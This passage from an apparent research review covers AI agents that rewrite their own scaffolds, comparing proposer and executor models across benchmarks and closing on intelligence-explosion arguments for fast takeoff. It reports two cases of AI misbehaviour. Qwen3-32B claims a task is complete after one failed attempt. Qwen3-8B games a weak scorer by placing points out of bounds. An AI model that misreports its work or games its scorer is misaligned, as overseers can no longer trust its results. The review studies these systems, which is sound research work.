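| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

A model's own ability barely affected the value of its updates. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 fixes 74.2% of the bugs without any skills and Qwen3-32B only 3.6%, yet Qwen3-32B's updates helped slightly more. Updates from the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across the three benchmarks, compared with 4.4 points for those from Opus 4.6.

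For example, one SkillsBench task was to count events in a log of computing jobs, and Opus 4.6 failed it because it didn't filter for the events that mark a job as finished. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 then each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and Opus 4.6 solved the task with either one. The fix only required identifying the missing step, which a small model can do when it has the log of the failed attempt.

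The gaps between proposers are small in points, but so are the gains. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6's updates produced more than three times the gain of Qwen3.5-9B's. Opus 4.6's widest lead was 3.0 points, over Qwen3-235B on the same benchmark, where their unaided scores differ by 36 points. The ratio of those differences puts k at about 0.08, so a gain of three points would make the next gain about a quarter of a point larger. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B leads Opus 4.6 by a total of four tasks across the three executors. These results make a large k unlikely, at least for written skills, but they can't exclude a small one.

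### Why weak executors gain little

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, mid-strength models gained the most as executors. Small gains for strong models are unsurprising, since they already solve most of the tasks they can. But Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve and gained only 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0 on MCP-Atlas. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6. Taking the best result from three proposers also overstates the typical executor gain. For example, one proposer raised Haiku 4.5's SWE-bench score by 2.4 points, while the other two slightly lowered it.

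Lin and colleagues examined their SkillsBench runs and found two reasons for the weak models' small gains. The first is that the executor may never load the skill. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one run, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the loading command inside a larger action, which the program rejected as malformed.

The second is that the executor may load a skill and then not follow it. After loading a skill, Qwen3-32B followed it in 14% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 76%, according to a judge model. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as reliably as Opus 4.6 but followed them only 35% of the time. Adherence also declined during long tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. In one task, the skill listed several ways to turn an essay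 into an audiobook, in case the first one failed. Qwen3-32B tried the first, got an error, and reported that the task was complete without trying the others.

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend their money on a better executor rather than a better proposer. This advice suits scaffolds made of text, which the executor can fail to follow. Control code runs regardless of what the executor does, and writing it well may require a stronger proposer.

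### Nine proposers on Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tests proposers that can rewrite all of the scaffold's code. The executor is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. Each proposer gets up to 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve it, using scores and traces from 160 tasks. The final scaffold then runs on 448 held-out tasks in three domains: search (hard research and exam questions), office (professional documents and analysis) and general (everyday assistant work). Search and office each count for 40% of the overall score.

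| Proposer | Search | Office | General | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
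| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 6.2 |
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | |
| Human-engineered scaffolds | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | |

The choice of proposer matters a lot here. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than two and a half times as much as Gemma-4-31B, and the two leading commercial models came first and second. No proposer beat the human-engineered entry overall, although that entry combines a separate specialized scaffold for each of the three domains. Two proposers beat it in the general domain, but by only two tasks out of 64.

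About four fifths of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B comes from the search domain. The starting scaffold had no search tool, so the proposer had to build one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and fetch pages, and a cleaner that removes scripts and menus but keeps links. In the office domain, GPT-5.6 Sol made the agent record the file, page or cell behind each piece of evidence and recalculate important numbers. Those edits gained only 3.2 points, and no proposer gained more than 3.3 there.

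The proposer's model calls cost more than $500 with GPT-5.6 Sol and less than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost under $40, and GLM-5.2 achieved 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. These costs exclude the executor's rollouts and the grading.

### Stopping early and keeping the wrong version

Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 iterations. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped after 15, with about 800 of their 1,000 steps unused. Many proposers found their best scaffold early and then made it worse.

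DeepSeek V4 Pro reached its best search-set score, 46.5, in the third iteration. After that, it adjusted prompts and filters. It opened the raw traces only four times in the whole run. One of its changes required three searches before every answer, which tripled the running time and didn't help. The version it submitted scored 42.6.

Similarly, Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 in the tenth iteration, but later wrote a faulty checker that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. After repairs, it submitted a version that scored 45.4, and it attributed most of the 4.3-point drop to noise. Yet three tests of identical code earlier in the run had differed by only 2.2 points.

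Automatically keeping the candidate with the highest score, as most loops do, could prevent some of these losses. Evo-Bench leaves that choice to the proposer, so its results partly reflect how sensibly a model manages a long project rather than how good its best edit is. That skill matters in practice, but a few lines of code could supply some of it. Keeping the best version isn't enough on its own. Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best scaffold and still came second to last, because seven more iterations of small changes had found nothing better.

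Huang and colleagues also varied the budget for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, from 10 iterations in 24 hours to 20 iterations in 48. Both models' scores rose with each increase. On the search set, GLM-5.2 improved quickly until 36 hours and then leveled off, while Qwen3.7-Max improved steadily. But Qwen3.7-Max's full-budget run stopped after 15 iterations, which the 36-hour budget also allowed, so its last gain may have been partly luck.

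### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results most likely differ because the proposers had to make different kinds of edit. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a proposer mostly had to write down a missing step. In Evo-Bench, it had to build working software and keep it working through many revisions. Evo-Bench's office scores support this explanation. No missing tool held the agent back on those tasks, and the nine proposers finished within four points of one another in no clear order of strength, with Gemma-4-31B, which came last overall, beating Opus 4.8.

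The two studies also measured gains at different times. Lin and colleagues scored each task just before the proposer learned from it, so their averages include early tasks that ran with little or no help. If one proposer's lead grew steadily from zero to six points over the run, its average lead would be only three points. Evo-Bench scores only the final scaffold, after up to 20 iterations, so it would show the full six points.

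The starting points differed too. Evo-Bench began with a bare scaffold that scored 11.7 on search, where a good proposer could add more than 30 points. Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so no proposer could have added that much. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks whose scores depend on the quality of the scaffold, which makes differences between proposers easier to see.

The choice of tasks may have affected the ranking. Tasks were selected by running 12 scaffolds and keeping the tasks on which the generally better scaffolds did better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 had written those scaffolds, and the first three of these models then took the top three places. The tasks may favor the kinds of scaffold that these models tend to write.

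Chance is another possible cause, because each proposer had only one run. The scores from fourth to eighth place span less than three points, so their order means little. The ten-point gap between first and last is probably real, since scores for identical code varied by only about two points, but nobody repeated the searches to measure how much luck affects the edits a proposer finds. Runs with other executors provide some support, since GLM-5.2 beat Qwen3.7-Max as a proposer with all three executors tested, by 1.3 to 5.7 points.

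Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Evo²* that a proposer's skill can matter. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results of its own scaffold edits, and kept the executor, search procedure and starting scaffolds the same. The scaffolds it wrote after training scored 78.0 on Polyglot, compared with 61.8 before. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was five points and not statistically significant. The improvement came from changing the proposer's weights, so a loop with a frozen model can't produce it. It also came from practice at editing scaffolds, which may explain why general ability doesn't reliably predict which models propose well.

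### Scaffolds that move between models

Optimized wording doesn't transfer reliably between models, but scaffold code may transfer better. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a loop that improves the scaffold during the test, without access to the correct answers. The same frozen model solves the tasks, proposes the edits and chooses among them. The transfer test used 50 hard questions that the agent had to answer by writing database queries.

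DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its own score from 12% to 50% by developing scaffolds for itself. The researchers then gave those scaffolds, unchanged, to two other models. MiMo V2.5 improved from 32% to 56% and GPT-5.5 from 36% to 68%. MiMo V2.5 reached 52% with scaffolds it developed itself, so DeepSeek's scaffolds worked at least as well for it.

Most of this gain therefore seems to come from the procedure in the code, not from a special fit between the scaffold and one model. The evolved scaffold looks up how the database spells a value before using it in a query, works out which columns the question requires, and returns specific error messages for up to six attempts. These steps can help any model that makes careless mistakes with databases, so a weaker model can write a scaffold that helps a stronger one.

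The test was small, however, with one run per configuration on 50 questions that the starting scaffold had repeatedly failed. DeepSeek had also adapted the scaffolds to the same questions, so the result shows transfer to another model but not to new tasks.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, found much weaker transfer. They developed separate scaffolds for GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 difficult command-line tasks, then swapped them. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was not part of the search. Each score is an average of four attempts per task:

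| Executor and tasks | Starting scaffold | Other model's scaffold | Own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol, search tasks | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, search tasks | 56.8 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-6-sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.7 | 75.8 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 75.3 |

Each model did best with its own scaffold on both benchmarks. The other model's scaffold gave at most half the gain, and made GPT-6-sol worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is because the scaffolds had different edits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scaffold added four checks before accepting that a task was finished, while GPT-6-sol's restored lost terminal sessions and showed the model which files it had changed.

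The starting scaffolds probably account for much of the difference from TTHE. Wang and colleagues began with Terminus-2, an established agent that already had the basic features, so the remaining edits dealt more with each model's habits. Nie and colleagues began with a simple loop that lacked features almost any model could use. Adding basic features produces a one-time gain that can carry over to the next model. Corrections for a model's habits may keep adding gains for longer, but those gains may be lost when developers replace the model.

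### The missing measurement

Both main studies compare different models as proposers. Neither tests whether a better scaffold makes the same model a better proposer, which is what a loop with a frozen model needs. In Evo-Bench, every proposer works in the same hand-built scaffold, which its edits never change, and Lin and colleagues gave all their proposers the same instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the proposer's scaffold matters. In one experiment from *Evo²*, GPT-5-mini filled every role with its weights frozen. It solved 48.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks with a search procedure in which it diagnosed and then revised each edit, and between 19% and 24% with four older procedures, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The comparison slightly favors the new procedure, because its score came from the better of two final scaffolds, while each older procedure's score came from one. With Claude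 Haiku 4.5, the new procedure led the best older one by less than three points. People designed the new procedure, so the result doesn't show that a loop can find a better one itself. The improvement@k tests of hyperagents did show that, but they started from an improver that barely worked.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) uses a starting point closer to normal. As in Self-Harness, one frozen model both solves the tasks and edits the scaffold it works in. After five rounds starting from a 49-line program, scores on held-out tasks rose by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3, 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.9 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. They fell by 9.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, which also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a standard scaffold.

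GPT-5.6 Luna's failure shows that the feedback can also make results worse. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages when the history grew too long. This removed information that the agent needed, so tasks took more steps. GPT-5.6 Luna misclassified the extra steps as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%, and the loop had no test that could reject a harmful edit.

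In both families the stronger model gained more, as in Evo-Bench. But each model was both proposer and executor, so the results don't show which role accounts for the larger gain. They also don't show whether the evolving scaffold improved the proposals. Testing that would take a comparison with the proposer kept in the original 49-line scaffold, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. Xu didn't run one, but it might not need many repetitions, because three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within one point of each other.

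## How gains change over successive rounds

Let ρ be the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's. If the remaining problems never got harder, ρ would equal 1 + k, with k defined as in the last section.

Suppose the first round gains g points and ρ stays constant. For ρ below 1, the total gain approaches a limit:

g + gρ + gρ² + … = g / (1 − ρ)

With a first gain of 5 points and ρ = 0.7, the next rounds add 3.5, 2.45 and 1.7 points, and the total can never exceed 5/0.3, about 16.7. The total reaches 16.2 after ten rounds. If ρ is 0.9, the limit is 50. If ρ is 1, every round adds 5 points and the total has no limit. If ρ is 1.1, the total reaches about 80 after ten rounds and keeps growing faster.

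So the test for compounding is whether ρ stays above 1. This is hard to check because distinguishing a 5-point gain from a 3.5-point gain requires measuring a 1.5-point difference, and many of the search sets above are too small for that.

### Thirteen rounds of travel planning

The travel-planning experiments that Tian and colleagues published in October 2026 come with an unusually complete log. The agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions and writes a plan for a trip of several days. In each round the proposer, Kimi K3, read a summary of the results and suggested two edits. The loop kept the better one if it passed a set of checks. This is the log for Qwen3.5-4B:

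| Round | Edit kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting scaffold | 0.156 |
| 1 | Corrected format for submitting plans | 0.204 |
| 2 | File of lessons on writing the final plan | 0.221 |
| 3 | Self-check, which never ran because its prompt file was missing | 0.225 |
| 4–5 | None | 0.225 |
| 6 | Tool for looking up coordinates | 0.247 |
| 7 | Automatic correction of citations | 0.243 |
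| 8 | Tool for checking that a plan is complete | 0.282 |
| 9 | Change to the checkpoint halfway through a task | 0.281 |
| 10 | Checkpoint before submission | 0.288 |
| 11 | Detection of plans that break off early | 0.305 |
| 12 | None | 0.269 |
| 13 | Tool for sorting flights by time | 0.292 |

The drop after round 11 followed a change in the test settings that doubled the model's text limit. The same scaffold scored 0.305 before the change and 0.269 after.

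The first round gained 0.048 and the whole run 0.136. If the gains had followed the formula, ρ would be about 0.65. But they were uneven, and Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise, so only rounds 1 and 8 produced a clear gain. The larger Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.305 to 0.390 over five rounds, with 0.072 of that gain coming in the first, which implies a ρ of only about 0.15. Every edit the loop kept in this run changed the lessons file. In the first three rounds, the loop rejected each new tool because the agent never called it.

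Both models also improved on the held-out tasks, the 4B by 0.133 and the 9B by 0.119.

A flat stretch doesn't always mean that a loop has finished. In an earlier 9B run, one lucky score was so high that the loop rejected the next eight candidates. The same team also ran 13 rounds on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-navigation tasks, where the 9B model's score rose from 0.234 to 0.375. A single edit in round 10, which kept the last two web pages in the prompt instead of only the last one, accounts for 0.12 of that gain. An estimate of ρ after nine rounds would have predicted almost no further progress. The final scaffold also scored higher on 117 unseen tasks, 0.344 compared with 0.256.

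### What the loop fixed and what it left

To find out what the edits had changed, Tian and colleagues sorted every attempt with an automatic checker. A plan that scored at least 0.5 counted as healthy. Any other attempt went into the first of these four classes that fitted it:

1. Unsupported claims. Nothing the agent had retrieved supported at least half of the plan's factual claims, or the agent passed the final check with open items.
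2. Scaffold friction. The scaffold's own rules got in the way, for example by blocking ten or more tool calls.
3. Loops. The agent made the same tool call three or more times, or used at least 90% of its allowed steps.
4. Poor plans. None of these signs appeared, but the plan still scored below 0.5.

These are the shares of attempts on the search set, in percent:

| Outcome | 4B, start | 4B, end | 9B, start | 9B, end |
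|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14.3 | 31.8 | 26.7 | 40.6 |
| Unsupported claims | 8.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| Scaffold friction | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Loops | 64.1 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 16.7 |
| Poor plans | 9.9 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.0 |

Loops fell sharply with both models, but poor plans nearly tripled with the 4B model and hardly changed with the 9B. This is partly because only finished plans can count as poor, and many attempts that used to end in a loop now ended in a bad itinerary.

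A simple identity separates the two effects. Let r be the share of tasks on which the agent delivers a readable plan, and q̄ the average score of the delivered plans. An undelivered plan scores zero, so S = r q̄. If the new values are r′ and q̄′, then

ΔS = r′q̄′ − r q̄ = q̄Δr + r′Δq̄

where Δr = r′ − r and Δq̄ = q̄′ − q̄. With the 4B model, delivery rose from 59% to 88% and average quality from 0.266 to 0.332. The first term is 0.266 × 0.29, or 0.077, and the second is 0.88 × 0.066, or 0.058. A loop that improved only delivery could never have pushed the score above 0.266, the quality of the plans the model was already writing.

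Even the 0.058 rise in average score came mostly from a change in which tasks the agent delivered plans for, rather than from better planning. On tasks where the model delivered a plan both with the evolved scaffold and with no scaffold components, the average score differed by only 0.011 on the search set and 0.022 on the held-out tasks. The 9B model already delivered 97% of its plans, so nearly all of its gain came from the second term.

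Five rounds raised delivery for MiniCPM5-2B, a weaker model, from 61% to 71%, but average quality fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The two changes largely cancelled, so the score barely moved. Two other small models that wrote similarly poor plans also showed no measurable gain.

Loops are easier for a scaffold to fix than poor plans because a loop shows up in the log as a repeated call, which a rule can detect without any information about travel. The log of a poor plan looks normal, and improving the plan means choosing better hotels and routes, which depends more on the model's judgment.

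### What the proposer could not see

The proposer also had little chance to identify why the plans were poor. Its summary opened with statistics about the scaffold's checkpoint and final check. When Tian and colleagues removed the checkpoint from the finished scaffolds, neither model's score changed measurably, but removing the lessons file lowered the score on held-out tasks by 0.120 with the 4B model and 0.076 with the 9B.

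The summary counted attempts in each of the four classes, but not violations of each constraint. Unlike the coding agent in Meta-Harness, the proposer had no tools for looking further, and it couldn't change which statistics the loop recorded. As a result, one fault went undetected for the whole 9B run. The agent submitted several drafts of a plan instead of one in 25.5% of attempts at the start and 25.0% at the end.

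In a later run with Gemma 4 12B, the summary began with the violated constraints. Scores rose by 0.019 on the search set and 0.012 on held-out tasks, both within noise. This suggests that showing the proposer which constraints were violated isn't always enough to improve scores. The result doesn't settle whether better information would have helped the Qwen models, since Gemma is a different model.

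### Why a bounded score must level off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general argument about when repeated revision levels off. Let V₀ be the starting quality on a scale that ends at 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. The quality after T rounds is V₀ plus all the gains so far, and it can't exceed 1. So

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀

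for any number of rounds. If the gains are positive and their total is finite, they must eventually shrink toward zero. The same holds for any fixed ceiling below 1.

The paper links the ceiling to the set of changes an agent can reach. If that set stays fixed, the gains must eventually run out. They can continue indefinitely only if the set keeps growing, and even then they may not, because each addition might help less than the last. An agent could enlarge the set without any change to the model's weights, for example by writing a script that tests parts of a program in isolation and reusing it to check patches it previously couldn't verify.

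The argument about frozen models assumes that rewriting the scaffold can expand the set of reachable changes, and that the weights still impose an ultimate limit. If both hold, the gains from a loop with a frozen model must eventually level off, but they could speed up first. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety audits should follow scaffold changes as well as new training runs.

The theorem is correct, but a finite total doesn't require each gain to be smaller than the last. A score of 40 could rise by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points and still be at 71. The theorem also doesn't estimate where the ceiling is or how many rounds it takes to reach it.

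The executor's weights also don't always limit performance, because a scaffold can contain any program, including one that solves the task without calling the executor, as Meta-Harness found on ALFWorld. For such tasks, the limit is what the proposer can write.

### Two sets of data on repeated revision

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured gains per round, though their agents revised a program and not their own scaffold. Two Claude models each had four rounds to fix 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, with three kinds of feedback and five runs per bug, for 1,650 runs in total. These are the average gains in the best score so far, measured as the share of tests passed:

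| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

For Sonnet, ρ is about 0.43 in both steps. For Haiku, it is 0.37 in the first step and 0.92 in the second. But solved bugs can't improve further, so they add zeros to the later averages. Among the 275 Sonnet runs with the most detailed feedback, the number with room left to improve fell from 113 to 49. The remaining bugs were also harder. The loop stopped as soon as a fix passed, so the effect of further revision on solved bugs is unknown.

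Their second dataset consists of 401 AI-assisted programming sessions at a software company. They counted the lines added and deleted in each commit (a saved set of changes). This count fell during 70% of the sessions with more than one commit. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before, which looks like a ρ of 0.77. However, the factor was 0.86 in 9,395 sessions that human programmers recorded before AI tools arrived.

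People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the decline isn't specific to AI agents or frozen weights. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of improvement, because a one-line correction can matter more than the thousand lines before it.

### Measures without a built-in plateau

Besides hiding compounding near 100%, a fixed benchmark can create a false appearance of it. Suppose every task starts with a 5% chance of success, and each round doubles the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

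| Round | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 62.7 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 77.1 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 87.1 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 93.1 | 6.0 |

Gains appear to compound in the first five rounds and saturate in the last three, even though every round multiplied the odds of success by the same factor. A ρ above 1 on a hard benchmark is therefore no better evidence of compounding than a ρ below 1 on an easy benchmark is of saturation.

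Several measures reduce this problem:

- Odds instead of percentages. This removes the curve in the table, but it becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%, where a few tasks decide the result.
- Quantities with no nearby maximum, such as the running time of a program or the length of the tasks an agent can complete.
- The number of rollouts the loop needs for a gain of a given size.
- Gains from the same starting point, as in the improvement@k tests of hyperagents, so that later improvers don't face harder problems.

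Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would combine some of these ideas. It would keep the model fixed and compare agents with no tools, agents that can run tests, agents that can also search code, and agents that can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would revise the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a success. The researchers would also count how many tasks each agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that count rises with better scaffolds, the scaffold has expanded the set of tasks the model can solve.

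Ceiling effects can't explain every plateau in the existing data. The travel-planning runs stopped improving at 0.29 and 0.39 out of 1. The Darwin Gödel Machine ended at 50%, and several Evo-Bench proposers peaked early with scores below 50.

### Training on the evolved scaffold's successes

One way to raise the ceiling is to train the model on what worked. Tian and colleagues had each Qwen model attempt the search tasks repeatedly in its evolved scaffold and kept up to three of the best attempts per task. That gave 82 examples for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the model's own replies in those attempts. These are the scores on held-out tasks:

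| Model and weights | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with adapter | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with adapter | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Adding the adapter to the starting scaffold produced about as large a gain as the whole scaffold search. The 4B model gained more from both together than from either alone. With the 9B model, the two gains overlapped almost completely. They add up to 0.250, but the actual gain from using both was 0.126.

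The 9B adapter also reduced poor planning, which the scaffold search hadn't done. On held-out tasks in the starting scaffold, poor plans fell from 28% of attempts to 5%, and the healthy share rose from 28% to 53%. Training all the weights on a larger set of examples beat the adapters by about 0.04.

A control experiment with the 9B model tested whether extra training of any kind would have helped. The researchers trained a placebo adapter on the same prompts, with the replies shuffled so that each prompt had a reply from a different step. It scored 0.152 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.379 for the untrained model that night and 0.426 for the real adapter. The placebo agent also took 52 to 65 turns per task, while the untrained model took 19. The result rules out a general benefit from training on text of this kind, but the control is harsh because training on wrong replies actively harms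 the model.

The training data also show that the frozen 9B model could have scored higher. All 98 examples came from attempts that scored above 0.6, and they covered 40 of the 48 search tasks. So in 12 tries per task, the untrained model wrote at least one good plan for 83% of the tasks, while its average score was about 0.4. A scaffold that could select the best of 12 plans would have done much better without any training, but the loop never built one.

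Training didn't absorb every kind of gain. On WebArena-Lite, the model with adapters trained the same way scored within noise of the original model, with either scaffold. Most of the gain on this benchmark came from showing the model a second web page, and a model can't learn to use a page that isn't in its prompt. Tian and colleagues infer that training can absorb changes in what a model does but not changes in what it sees. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible.

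### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

Some systems alternate between editing the scaffold and training the weights. SIA, from Hebbar and colleagues, edits until progress stalls, then trains by reinforcement learning. On the Chinese criminal charges task, accuracy stalled at 50.0% with scaffold edits and rose to 70.1% with training. But the training rewards came from running the model's programs on the test cases, so the 70.1% isn't a true held-out result.

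Another task was to speed up a calculation used in predicting protein structures. Scaffold edits made the program only 1.14 times as fast as the first version, with a running time of 12,483 microseconds. After training, it took 1,017 microseconds, 14 times as fast as the first version. The best earlier program took 1,161 microseconds, so the scaffold search had stalled far short of what was possible. However, the team didn't test whether using the same amount of computation to continue the scaffold search would have achieved more. They also warn that scaffold edits and training both optimize against the same fixed scorer, so the final combination may look strong but fail when conditions change.

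In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one small model, Qwen3-8B, both to solve tasks and to edit the scaffold, and trained it on the results. One task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The local scorer was deliberately weak and didn't check the boundary, and the model at first exploited this by placing points outside it. A second scorer that the model couldn't edit detected the exploit, and the model then repaired the local scorer.

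The score leveled off at 0.0219 after the repair when the weights were frozen, and reached 0.0361, about 65% higher, when they were trained. The size of the difference is uncertain because Luo and colleagues report only one run of each version, and the trained version used more computation.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, ran three rounds in which GPT-5.5 edited the scaffold and a small Qwen model then trained on successful attempts. They compared the result with established methods that change only the scaffold or only the weights. For Qwen3-4B, the success rates were:

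| Benchmark | Best scaffold-only method | Best weights-only method | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop (chains of tool calls) | 44.6 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| SearchQA (questions that need several sources) | 30.3 | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| TMDB (requests to a film database) | 45.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| API-Bank (using outside services) | 54.4 | 72.8 | 77.2 |

Training alone beat scaffold search alone on every benchmark, by 5 to 19 points, and combining the two added another 2 to 12. Small models have a lot of room to improve at using tools, so the advantage of training may be smaller for a leading model. The scaffold edits also came from a much stronger model, so this is only partly self-improvement.

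These systems show that new weights can restart progress after a scaffold search has stalled. The gains would compound only if each cycle of search and training made the next one more productive. The travel-planning experiment covers only one cycle, and the comparisons in the other three measure the joint methods' overall results, not whether later cycles gained more than earlier ones.

### When a new model replaces the scaffold

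The other way to raise the ceiling on gains is to wait for a better model, but a better model can make earlier scaffold work useless. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described one case from a scaffold for building complete applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so the scaffold cleared the text at intervals and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early in this way, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model.

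The scaffold also divided each project into one-feature sprints. The engineer removed the sprints too, because Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without them. A separate agent that tested the finished application remained useful, but only for the parts that were still difficult for the new model. The engineer concluded that better models change which scaffolds are useful but don't narrow the range.

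Evidence from ten models partly supports this. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with OpenCode, a full coding product. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max, and it was only 0.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode there, with leads of 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

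Scaffold parts that correct a model's weaknesses tend not to last as long as other parts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes detailed instructions, which a stronger model may not need, from the management of long tasks, which some scaffold has to handle whenever the work exceeds the model's text limit. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) describes one agent project, DeepAgents, that is removing parts and another, Pi, that is adding session records and ways to recover from failures.

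The loss from moving a scaffold to another model can be much larger than GPT-6-sol's on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which covers agents for software security, a scaffold optimized for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. Building a new scaffold takes only a few hundred training attempts, so it is practical to start again when the model changes. The rounds before and after the change then don't form a single series. A jump when the new model arrives reflects progress in model training, and the scaffold loop's ρ has to be estimated again from the next few rounds.

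## What the record says about fast takeoff

In most experiments so far, a scaffold loop gains a lot in its first few rounds and little afterwards. How much this matters for takeoff depends on why people expected a fast one. The main arguments for fast takeoff are older than language models and were not made with prompts or coding agents in mind.

### The case for an explosion

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the most careful case for fast takeoff. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. The paper compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The chain reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on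 average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. This average, called the multiplication factor, plays the same role as ρ, the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's.

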